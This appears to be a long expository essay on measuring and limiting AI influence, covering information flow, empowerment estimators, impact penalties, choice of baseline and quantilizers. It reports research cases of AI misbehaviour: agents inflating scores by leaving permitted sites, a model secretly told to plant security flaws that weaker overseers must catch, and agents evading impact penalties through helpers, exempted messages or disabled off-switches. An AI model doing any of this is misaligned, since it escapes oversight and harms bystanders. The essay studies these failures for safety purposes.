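I(X→Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

Information flow is the mutual information between two variables, X and Y, when someone sets X directly, using each value as often as it normally occurs. Empowerment is the largest flow that any choice of frequencies could produce.

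The flow is zero for the oracle whose unseen answers matched every evacuation only because both followed the river.

Records can be even less informative than that case suggests. To adapt one of Ay and Polani's examples, suppose an oracle and a human inspector both repeat what a river gauge reads, which is "high" half the time. One dam authority always obeys the oracle. A second follows the two reports when they agree and tosses a coin when they disagree. Because the reports have always agreed, both authorities have identical records. But if somebody sets the inspector's report by hand, the flow from the oracle's answer to the evacuation is 1 bit for the first authority and 0.31 bits for the second. No analysis of the records could reveal this difference, so somebody has to make the oracle and the inspector disagree to detect it.

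A mistaken model can also make an agent seem to have influence it lacks. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a toy system that follows an outside timetable seems to have one bit of empowerment if the modeller treats the timetable as the agent's choice, but it has none under the correct model.

### Cutting the wire

Holding other causes fixed, as in the example of the two authorities, can hide a real influence. Suppose the oracle copies the gauge, and an alarm sounds whenever the two disagree. The alarm stays silent only because the oracle's answer always matches the gauge. But if an experimenter sets the gauge by hand, the oracle copies the new reading. Its answer can't vary while the gauge stays fixed, so the flow from the answer to the alarm is zero.

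Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, raised this objection and proposed a different test. They treat each causal link as a wire. To measure a link, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding the loose end with random values that are as common as the usual ones. They then compare the probabilities before the cut, P, with those after it, Q, using the KL divergence, which is the average number of bits by which one distribution departs from another:

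D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂ (P / Q)

Cutting the wire from the oracle to the alarm lowers the probability that the alarm stays silent from 1 to 1/2, so the link has a strength of log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

The paper's example is a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also the most eager to get it. Cutting the link between deciding to have the vaccine and getting it means giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people. The measure is how much this would change the pattern of infections.

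This test can seriously understate the influence of advice. Suppose an authority asks three copies of the same oracle and follows the majority. The copies always agree, so cutting any one wire changes nothing, and each copy scores zero. Cutting all three wires at once gives 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that a set of links can matter even when no single link does, but a regulator who tested the copies one at a time would conclude that the AI had no influence.

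The measure doesn't divide credit among causes either, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes, and its inventors never meant it to. An oracle that only repeats the gauge reading gets the full bit for an obedient authority's decisions, although the river determined all of them.

*Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the idea to an agent's actions, one situation at a time. Like information flow, it measures actual influence, whereas channel capacity measures potential influence. Janzing and colleagues prefer to measure actual influence because the effects of rare values are hard to estimate from data. That makes sense for vaccines, but an AI's rare outputs, such as the dam oracle's first "no", may be the ones to worry about.

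### Estimating the empowerment of language models

A robot on a tiled floor has few enough states to count, but an agent that works through text has too many. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, yet a program that counts strings would count them as two. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) introduces an estimator called EELMA to deal with this problem. It uses records of an agent's runs and needs no list of goals.

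EELMA first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to pick out the state that really followed from among states taken from other runs. It does this in two ways, once using the current state and the agent's action, and once using the current state alone. Each way gives a score to the true later state, and the estimate is the average difference:

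estimate = average of [score(state, action, later state) − score(state, later state)]

If the action has no effect on what follows, it doesn't help predict the later state, and the two scores are equal on average. That state is a random number of steps ahead, with smaller numbers more likely.

It measures an agent's actual influence by estimating "effective" empowerment, which is the mutual information produced by the actions the agent takes rather than the maximum its possible actions could produce.

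Song and colleagues tested the EELMA estimator on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. They could also calculate the true values for both by counting. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. When they paraphrased the descriptions, the error in the grid world was about 0.30 bits for counting and 0.05 for EELMA.

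When agents were not told to reason before acting, their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Remembering the last three steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families showed no clear effect of size. Across these variations, agents with more empowerment tended to earn more reward.

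The web-browsing results are more mixed. On WebArena, a set of practice websites, the researchers ran four models on four sites. On three of the sites, empowerment and performance had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, perhaps because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices. Across all 16 model-site pairs, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

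The performance score here depends on speed as well as success. On the copy of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of its tasks and GPT-4o 14%, but GPT-4o had the better performance score because it took fewer steps. GPT-4o also had the higher empowerment, at 0.71 bits against 0.39 for o3. All four models are far weaker than those of late 2026.

Some high scores came from effects unrelated to the task. In 40% of its runs on the Reddit copy, a Qwen model left for outside websites such as the real Reddit, which raised its score while it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues say this artificially inflated the score, but a safety tester would want to know about it. In a customer-service test where all the models did badly, the smaller ones invented invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages that counted as influence.

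In the test most relevant to safety, an agent had to find a hidden username and password before it could use a shop's administration pages. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. (The estimate can fall below zero even though true mutual information can't.) So the method can flag when an agent gains access, even if nobody has specified in advance that logins matter.

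A monitor could not rely on effective empowerment, a measure that depends on variation in what the agent does. An agent that always typed the correct password would score zero for doing so, and an AI that pursues a single aim without hesitating might score close to zero.

### Assistants that empower their users

Other researchers have used empowerment as a goal for AI assistants, because it could let an assistant help people without first working out what they want. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. Their method takes code that people have written, finds the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability, and trains the assistant to write that continuation and then stop.

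In a study with 18 programmers, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the accepted characters. This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point, but weaker evidence about empowerment. The method uses the predictability of text as a stand-in for empowerment and doesn't measure what the programmers could achieve.

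Helping one person in a shared space can also take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to help with whatever goal the user seemed to have. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant that acted at random.

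| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

More power made the choice of goal matter much more, though it did not always make the assistant worse for the bystander. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowering assistant already modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander.

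The figures depend on using a random assistant as the baseline. In one layout the bystander starts out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant leaves it there. This counts as disempowerment because an assistant that pushed boxes at random would sometimes have let the bystander out. If the baseline were no assistant, the bystander would have lost nothing.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. It made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals with this reward.

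### Nine bits of useless switches

A person may gain nothing from being empowered by an assistant, because empowerment counts outcomes whether or not anyone cares about them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example of a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps in which to reach it. One assistant blocks all four goals but provides a panel of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. Another assistant disables the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person can then reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximised empowerment would choose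 the panel.

The relationship provably does hold in the other direction, so anyone who can reliably attain many different goals must have high empowerment. For example, if a person has two incompatible goals and can attain whichever one they choose 90% of the time, their empowerment is at least 0.53 bits. Low empowerment therefore rules out a wide ability to get what one wants, though high empowerment does not guarantee that ability. This makes empowerment a poor goal for an assistant, but limiting it is a reasonable way to restrain an AI, provided that people remember how much harm a single bit can do.

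### When the actions are sentences

Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment, as they measure it, doesn't capture indirect influence on the beliefs and decisions of others. An oracle has only this kind of influence. To measure its empowerment, an investigator would need a table with a row for every answer and a column for every outcome, showing how likely each outcome is if someone forces the oracle to give that answer. The standard method of calculating capacity takes such a table as given (*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, 2012). The builder of a grid world can write the table down, but an investigator would have to model an oracle's readers to fill in its table.

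Suppose a dam authority evacuates the valley 5% of the time after reading an oracle's message "the dam will hold", 60% of the time after "the dam may fail" and 95% of the time after "leave tonight". If we record only whether the valley is evacuated, the oracle's empowerment is 0.71 bits, and the middle message does not increase it. Now suppose the authority's own gauge reads high, and the same messages lead to evacuation 90%, 95% and 99% of the time. The oracle's empowerment falls to 0.03 bits. The table of probabilities therefore has to take into account what else the readers know and fear at the time.

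It would also need an enormous number of rows, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. Grouping answers by meaning, as EELMA does, would reduce that number, but sentences that look alike can have very different effects. For example, swapping the last two digits in an instruction to pay money into account 4471 would direct the money to account 4417.

Choosing the columns, which represent the possible outcomes, is no easier. If the outcomes include the contents of the authority's archive, where a clerk files every answer, each answer produces a different outcome. The oracle's empowerment then equals the full capacity of its output channel even if nobody acts on its answers, just as the robot scored 11.6 bits once its sensor logged its own moves. If the only outcomes are that the valley empties or that it does not, empowerment cannot exceed one bit, even if some answers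 cause an orderly departure and others a deadly panic. The investigator must also decide whether to measure the outcome that evening or a year later, when residents may have sold their houses or stopped believing warnings.

By the data-processing argument, an oracle's empowerment can't exceed the number of bits in its answer, and this ceiling holds without any of the modelling. The model only estimates how far below the ceiling the oracle is, and it can easily underestimate the oracle's empowerment by leaving out the one sentence that readers would react to strongly. Filling in the table would require giving people answers chosen by the experimenter and watching what they do. This is feasible for restaurant recommendations. For a dam, the authority could hold a drill, but officials who know it is a drill may not react as they would in a real emergency.

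## Comparing the world with and without the AI

Designers can also have an AI estimate its own influence before it acts and lose points for it. Armstrong and Levinstein developed this idea in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures how much the AI changes the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. The hope is that even a carelessly chosen task would then be fairly safe. An AI told only to make paperclips would make a few more than usual and leave everything else alone. The designers cap u at a level the AI can reach without much difficulty, and they leave R uncapped, so no amount of success can make up for an enormous impact.

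### The noisy wire

R compares the world in which the AI is on with one in which the attempt to switch it on failed. To make the second world possible, the signal that starts the AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that it doesn't. The AI compares the probabilities of future events given X with their probabilities given ¬X. The chance of a blocked signal can be as small as the designers like, because these conditional probabilities don't depend on it. A counterfactual oracle relies on a similar chance event that hides its answer from readers.

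The AI also runs inside a box, used here to hide whether the AI is running. If people could see that the signal had failed, they would probably try again, and their reaction would distort the comparison.

Even a harmless AI moves countless atoms, so R has to ignore most differences. Armstrong and Levinstein offer several ways to do this. In one, the designers list billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing prices in Shanghai. If V is one complete set of values for all of them,

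R = max over V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

The AI only predicts these quantities, so nobody has to measure them. An AI that took over the world would presumably disturb many of them.

However, this formula can miss a great deal. Suppose there are 100 independent quantities, each equally likely to be high or low. If an AI takes control of 90 of them and leaves ten to chance, each of the 1,024 remaining combinations has a probability of 1/1,024. R is then about 0.001, although its maximum is 1. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of all the differences, would be almost exactly 1. Armstrong and Levinstein do suggest that "softer" versions of their formula could work.

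A different penalty, R, measures how important it is to know whether the AI was on (X) or not (¬X). The designers collect many utility functions, covering everything people might care about, and many facts about the world. R is the largest change that learning X rather than ¬X would make to the expected value of any of these functions, whichever of the facts one already knows.

The last of these penalties depends on whether anyone could detect the AI's influence later. For example, if no trace remains of a person who may have lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. The AI models a perfect reasoner, perhaps 50 years from now, who reads a growing random sample of all the data in the world. The penalty depends on the share of the data the reasoner needs before the evidence for or against the AI's existence reaches ten to one. The paper sets R equal to that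 share, which has the sign backwards. Because U subtracts R, the AI would gain by being easy to detect, so R should be one minus the share.

### Why KL divergence fails

KL divergence looks like a natural choice for R because it measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. But here it is always infinite. It contains the ratio

P(world | ¬X) / P(world | X)

and any world in which the signal failed has probability zero given X. The AI would therefore face an infinite penalty even if it did nothing.

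Bounding the measure, which Armstrong and Levinstein suggest might work, isn't enough. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence that can't exceed one bit, would equal one bit whatever the AI did, because no complete world is possible under both distributions. The list of coarse quantities avoids this problem, since the air pressure in Dhaka can take the same value with or without the AI.

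### The message that escapes the penalty

A useful answer also has an impact. If the dam oracle's "no" would cause 40,000 people to evacuate a valley, a heavy penalty on impact will keep the oracle from giving that answer even when the dam is about to break.

The designers could start with a very large μ and lower it until the AI does something useful. But the AI might do nothing for a million steps and then behave dangerously at the next one. There may be no setting that is both safe and useful, because any useful act might have a large impact. Even the news that the AI has acted could affect economic policy or the development of other AIs.

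Armstrong and Levinstein therefore exempt the output. A second machine prints a random message if the AI is off, so that every message O is possible in both worlds, and the penalty becomes

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

Suppose O is "no". The authority evacuates the valley whether the "no" came from the AI or from the random machine, so the evacuation doesn't count towards the AI's influence. If the AI also took over a power station to run more calculations, that would still count.

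The exemption also applies to an order to launch missiles. The AI incurs no penalty for sending it, because a random machine that printed the same order would have started the same war. A short list of permitted answers can still limit the danger, but the impact penalty adds no protection against the message itself.

### A stock tip and a laser

Two workarounds are meant to permit a useful message without exempting everything that follows from it. In the first, people want to know which of 1,000 shares will do best over a year. The AI names one, or a random machine does if the AI is off. If the pick proves right, people announce at the end of the year that the advice was good. R then compares only worlds in which they make this announcement. The AI may raise the probability of the announcement from 1 in 1,000 to near certainty, but a world in which the AI succeeds should otherwise resemble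 one in which the random machine picked the right share by luck.

The announcement must not be too unlikely without the AI. Suppose people want a cure for a disease, a random guess has a one-in-a-trillion chance of naming one, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody falsely announces a cure. Nearly all the announcements in the comparison world are then false, so an AI that arranged a false announcement would match that world better than one that found a cure. The penalty also does not limit what happens when the tip fails, because it does not cover those worlds.

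The second workaround uses two AIs, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice supplies the horizontal coordinate and Bob the vertical one. Each is penalized for its impact only in worlds where the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the second coordinate, so each AI can give its correct coordinate without having a large impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits the asteroid.

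Alice has no reason to hide half of a dangerous message in her coordinate, because she plans as if the other half will never arrive. A dangerous pair could still occur by accident, as with the oracles that named bleach and ammonia. The scheme also fails if the AIs can see each other. Two robots would each have to act as though the other were off while watching it move, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined.

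### Counting the states an agent can still reach

None of these penalties came with an experiment. Researchers later built simpler ones and tested them on reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, started from the idea that a bad side effect usually makes something impossible that was possible before. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

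reach(x → y) = the largest achievable average of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the probability that the agent can get there at all. The penalty, called relative reachability, averages the losses over all states s:

d = average over s of max(reach(baseline → s) − reach(now → s), 0)

In one gridworld, a small world made of square tiles, a robot has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the robot can push it back later. Neither route lets the robot restore the exact starting position, because it ends up on the other side of the box. An agent that loses points only for making the starting position unreachable loses the same number on either route, so it takes the shorter one. Relative reachability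 penalizes pushing the box into the corner more heavily because that makes more states unreachable, and with this penalty the robot learned to take the longer route.

When there are many things to break, the average penalizes each new breakage less than the last. Suppose a room contains ten vases, the robot can break any of them, and γ is 1. Breaking one vase rules out half of all the combinations of broken and intact vases, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The tenth vase adds only 0.001, so a robot that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

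Relative reachability is related to empowerment, but it also depends on which outcomes the agent can reach. If a robot destroys one object and replaces it with another, the robot's empowerment may stay the same, but relative reachability falls for states that contain the first object.

### Keeping other goals attainable

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of other goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reason that designers will often give an agent the wrong goal and correct it later. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has told it what that is.

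For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward for its real task becomes

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 points if the robot does nothing. After the robot pushes the box into the corner, they are worth 10, 2 and 3. The changes add up to 5 and the original values to 20, so the penalty is λ × 0.25. If a move changed only the second value, from 6 to 5.5, the penalty would be λ × 0.025.

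The auxiliary goals can be random. In the box gridworld, five randomly generated goals were enough to keep the robot from pushing the box into the corner. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that many goals depend on the same things. A broken machine, for example, makes it harder for the factory to make any of the products it might produce.

In these gridworlds, the robot never finishes its task if λ is more than 1. Reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which every auxiliary goal is worth zero. The changes in the goals' values then equal their original values, so the penalty is λ. The robot's total for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is more than 1.

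AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses because a robot that disables its off-switch can pursue almost every goal better than one that lets itself be shut down. A penalty for losses alone would not apply to disabling the switch.

### The SafeLife experiment

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test, a video game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, and small disturbances can spread into large, chaotic ones. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large.

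Six months later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported a version of AUP that could handle it. The agents earned points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns didn't affect the points, but the researchers compared the green cells at the end of each game with where they would have been if the agent had never acted, and hid this comparison from the agents.

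This version used only one auxiliary goal. A neural network was trained on 100,000 frames of random play to compress each frame into a single number, and the auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent first learned how well it could pursue this goal from different positions, then trained on its real task with the AUP penalty. The table compares it with an agent trained by the same method, PPO, without the penalty.

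| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The higher rewards are surprising, since a penalty should make a task harder. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also happened to guide the agent's learning.

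A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting position caused fewer side effects than AUP in two of the three tasks without random new cells, but the agent also earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, it usually earned no reward.

These results come from levels on which the agents had trained. In further tests on the easiest task, AUP kept 98% of PPO's reward but still caused just over half of PPO's side effects. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although AUP always did better than PPO. Four or eight auxiliary goals should have made the agent more careful but worked worse than one, and the researchers could not explain why. At high values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

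### Side effects of language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents in evaluation, not in training. Side effects are still common in tests. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), 11 models each did 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. They took unauthorised actions, such as writing to the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% when the instructions were ambiguous. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses coding tasks chosen because they tend to cause harm. Leading agents completed over 95% of these tasks, but only 37% without doing damage.

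These tests compare an agent's actions with what the user permitted, not with what would have happened without the agent. This makes them much easier to score, but someone has to decide for every task what counts as permitted or harmful, which impact measures were meant to avoid.

Penalties have also had some success. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that do favours for one another, including some that harm an absent team. An explicit penalty for such harm cut the harmful share of these risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of requests the agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from the agents helping less.

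*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP so that weaker agents can supervise a stronger one. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and penalizes an action by the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default action. "Impact" here means a difference in the overseers' opinions rather than in the world.

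Their other change deals with the difficulty of choosing λ. After each decision, the system learns the loss ℓ, between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the failure rate people will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. A failure makes the agent more cautious and a success makes it slightly less so. If λ starts at λ₀, and the agent always picks the default action once λ reaches λ*, then after n decisions

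average loss ≤ α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

With a target of 5%, η = 0.3, λ₀ = 0 and λ* = 3, the bound allows at most 26 failures in 300 decisions. It holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as long as the default action is always safe.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a minimal, a medium and a thorough repair for each problem. It had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in about half of the thorough repairs. Ten overseers, all copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each repair. Always choosing the thorough repair solved 29% of the problems but let in a flaw 55% of the time. Always choosing the minimal repair solved 12% and let in no flaws. With a 5% target, the method let in flaws exactly 5% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems.

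The method met its target, but the overseers contributed little. Choosing the thorough repair at random for one problem in 11, and the minimal one otherwise, would also let in flaws about 5% of the time. It would solve about 13.5% of the problems, which differs from the method's result by two or three problems out of 300. The system also learned after every choice whether the repair had contained a flaw, which people often can't find out in practice. Overman and Bayati acknowledge this and say that a method for controlling long-run failure rates is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

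### Choosing the baseline

All these measures need a baseline, and a poorly chosen one can give the agent an incentive to cause harm. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, so agents with the relative reachability or AUP penalty took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it.

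If the baseline is instead the world in which the agent never acted, the customer can eat, but the agent may undo its own good work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so leaving it intact would count as a lasting difference, and the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. A low-impact AI that repaired a failing dam might damage it again for the same reason.

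Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once for moving the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. To detect delayed effects, the agent also predicts what would happen over the next few steps if it did nothing more. The researchers compared several designs on five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid.

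| Design | Box stuck in corner | Person bumped | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back | Pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
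| AUP, penalty for losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The table is better evidence about baselines than about the choice between states and goals. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used a stepwise baseline and penalized gains.

The stepwise baseline can also fail when doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway. The car would crash if the AI did nothing, so the AI is not penalized for any damage that the crash would have caused anyway. An oracle can face the same difficulty if people rely on its warnings and take silence to mean that all is well.

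The stepwise baseline also removes good reasons for an agent to undo its actions. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove the penalty. Lindner and colleagues argue that a good baseline would let an agent undo the steps it took on the way to its goal, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of reaching the goal. They suggest using a causal diagram to distinguish the two, but their method works only for tasks with a clear end point, and somebody has to supply the diagram.

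Even a good baseline doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. AUP can reflect such differences if the designers choose auxiliary goals that capture them, but then the designers again have to say what they value.

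### Chaotic side effects

Small actions can have large effects that nobody intended. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, feels differently about the day, and casts the vote that decides the result. If the penalty compared what actually happened with what would have happened without the AI, almost any action would count as a huge impact, and the AI would do nothing.

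They reply by comparing probabilities. If each candidate has an even chance of winning both before and after breakfast, the AI has had no measurable impact on the election, whoever wins. Lindner and colleagues support this approach, but in 2021 they knew of no one who had implemented it.

The reply works less well for an AI that predicts very accurately. If the AI can predict that a breakfast of apricots will lead to one candidate winning an election and a breakfast of biscuits to the other winning, the probabilities are no longer even, and choosing one breakfast over the other has a large predicted impact. Fewer actions may therefore count as low impact for a more capable AI. Using coarser quantities helps only partly, because the winner of an election is already coarse.

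### Acting through a helper

An agent may also avoid the penalty by building another agent. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a robot with a single auxiliary goal, reaching a red button, and a stepwise baseline. The robot builds a helper and programs it to stand still for two turns and then do whatever serves the robot's real task. After switching the helper on, the robot can still reach the button as quickly as before, so it incurs no penalty. From then on the robot does nothing, which is the baseline action, so it is never penalized, while the helper acts without any restrictions.

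The never-acted baseline gives more protection, but how much depends on what the penalty is for. If the robot is penalized for becoming better at reaching the button, it can build a helper that stands beside the button but will not obey an order to press it. The robot's own abilities haven't changed, so it avoids the penalty, although the robot and helper together are more powerful. If the robot is penalized for becoming worse at reaching the button, a helper is less useful as a loophole, because a robot that gives the helper its only pair of legs loses an ability and is penalized. Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit power, much more than they undermine relative reachability.

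One possible defence is to predict what will happen after the robot builds the helper and penalise the robot in advance for the helper's actions. Armstrong replies, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that the penalty for building the helper must be larger than the penalty for doing the task itself, and that the robot receives no further penalty once the helper exists.

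*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping its off-switch working, telling the truth, keeping its impact low using a version of AUP, and, last, doing its task. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that the agent breaks any of the safety rules, even if it creates further agents. The limit becomes looser as the agent's learned versions of these goals become less accurate. If an adversary can modify the agent freely, no general method can determine whether it will ever break the rules.

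Anyone who reads an oracle's answer could become its helper. The oracle can print a plan and then take no action for years while people carry it out. A stepwise penalty covers those years only if the oracle predicts its readers' actions when it answers and counts them as its own impact. But counting all of those actions brings back the difficulty that led Armstrong and Levinstein to exempt the message.

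### Many small impacts

A group of AIs can have a large impact even if each has a small one. Suppose 1,000 AI advisers each tell a client to withdraw $1 million from the same bank, which has $500 million in cash. The bank fails, but switching off any one adviser would still leave $999 million in withdrawals, so each adviser can correctly calculate that it made no difference to the failure.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, which removes any reason to work together. This doesn't save the bank, because an adviser that ignores the other 999 expects a withdrawal of $1 million, which the bank can easily pay, so its estimated impact is still close to zero. The laser that deflects the asteroid works the same way because Alice and Bob each have a low impact only if each leaves the other out of the calculation.

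Comparing the actual world with one in which all 1,000 advisers are switched off would reveal the effect. This requires deciding which AIs belong to the group, even if they come from competing companies that don't share their plans.

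## Measuring how far an AI departs from a trusted human

Impact penalties usually compare an AI with having no AI. Another possible baseline is a person already trusted to do the same job. If a dam authority would act on any report from its chief engineer, a report by an AI should worry the authority only to the extent that the engineer would have been unlikely to write the same report.

This changes which bits count. A page of English carries far too many bits for the counting bound to be of use, but an AI that imitated the engineer perfectly would choose none of them for purposes of its own. Let H(y) be the probability that the engineer writes page y, and P(y) the probability that the AI does. The AI's departure on that page, in bits, is

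log₂ (P(y) / H(y))

If an AI always writes the same page, and the engineer would write that page one time in 1,024, the AI departs from her by ten bits, however long the page is.

### Sampling from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that researches the risks of advanced AI, built a design called a quantilizer on this idea. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her results. The designers start with a distribution γ over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. They rank the actions by how well each should serve the AI's goal and keep the top-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the total probability. The AI then picks one of these at random, in proportion to γ.

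Each action that stays in becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability stays in.) So for every action a, the quantilizer's probability Q satisfies

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a) c(a)

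The AI's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the person's. If human traders would choose a market-crashing plan one time in a million, an AI that samples from the best 1% of their plans will choose one at most one time in 10,000. The designers don't have to know c in advance, so the guarantee covers harms they forgot to mention in the goal.

Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee does better at the goal. If a strategy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as γ does, the guarantee would fail for a harm that only that action causes. Every strategy with the guarantee must therefore stay within this cap, and a strategy does best by giving the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

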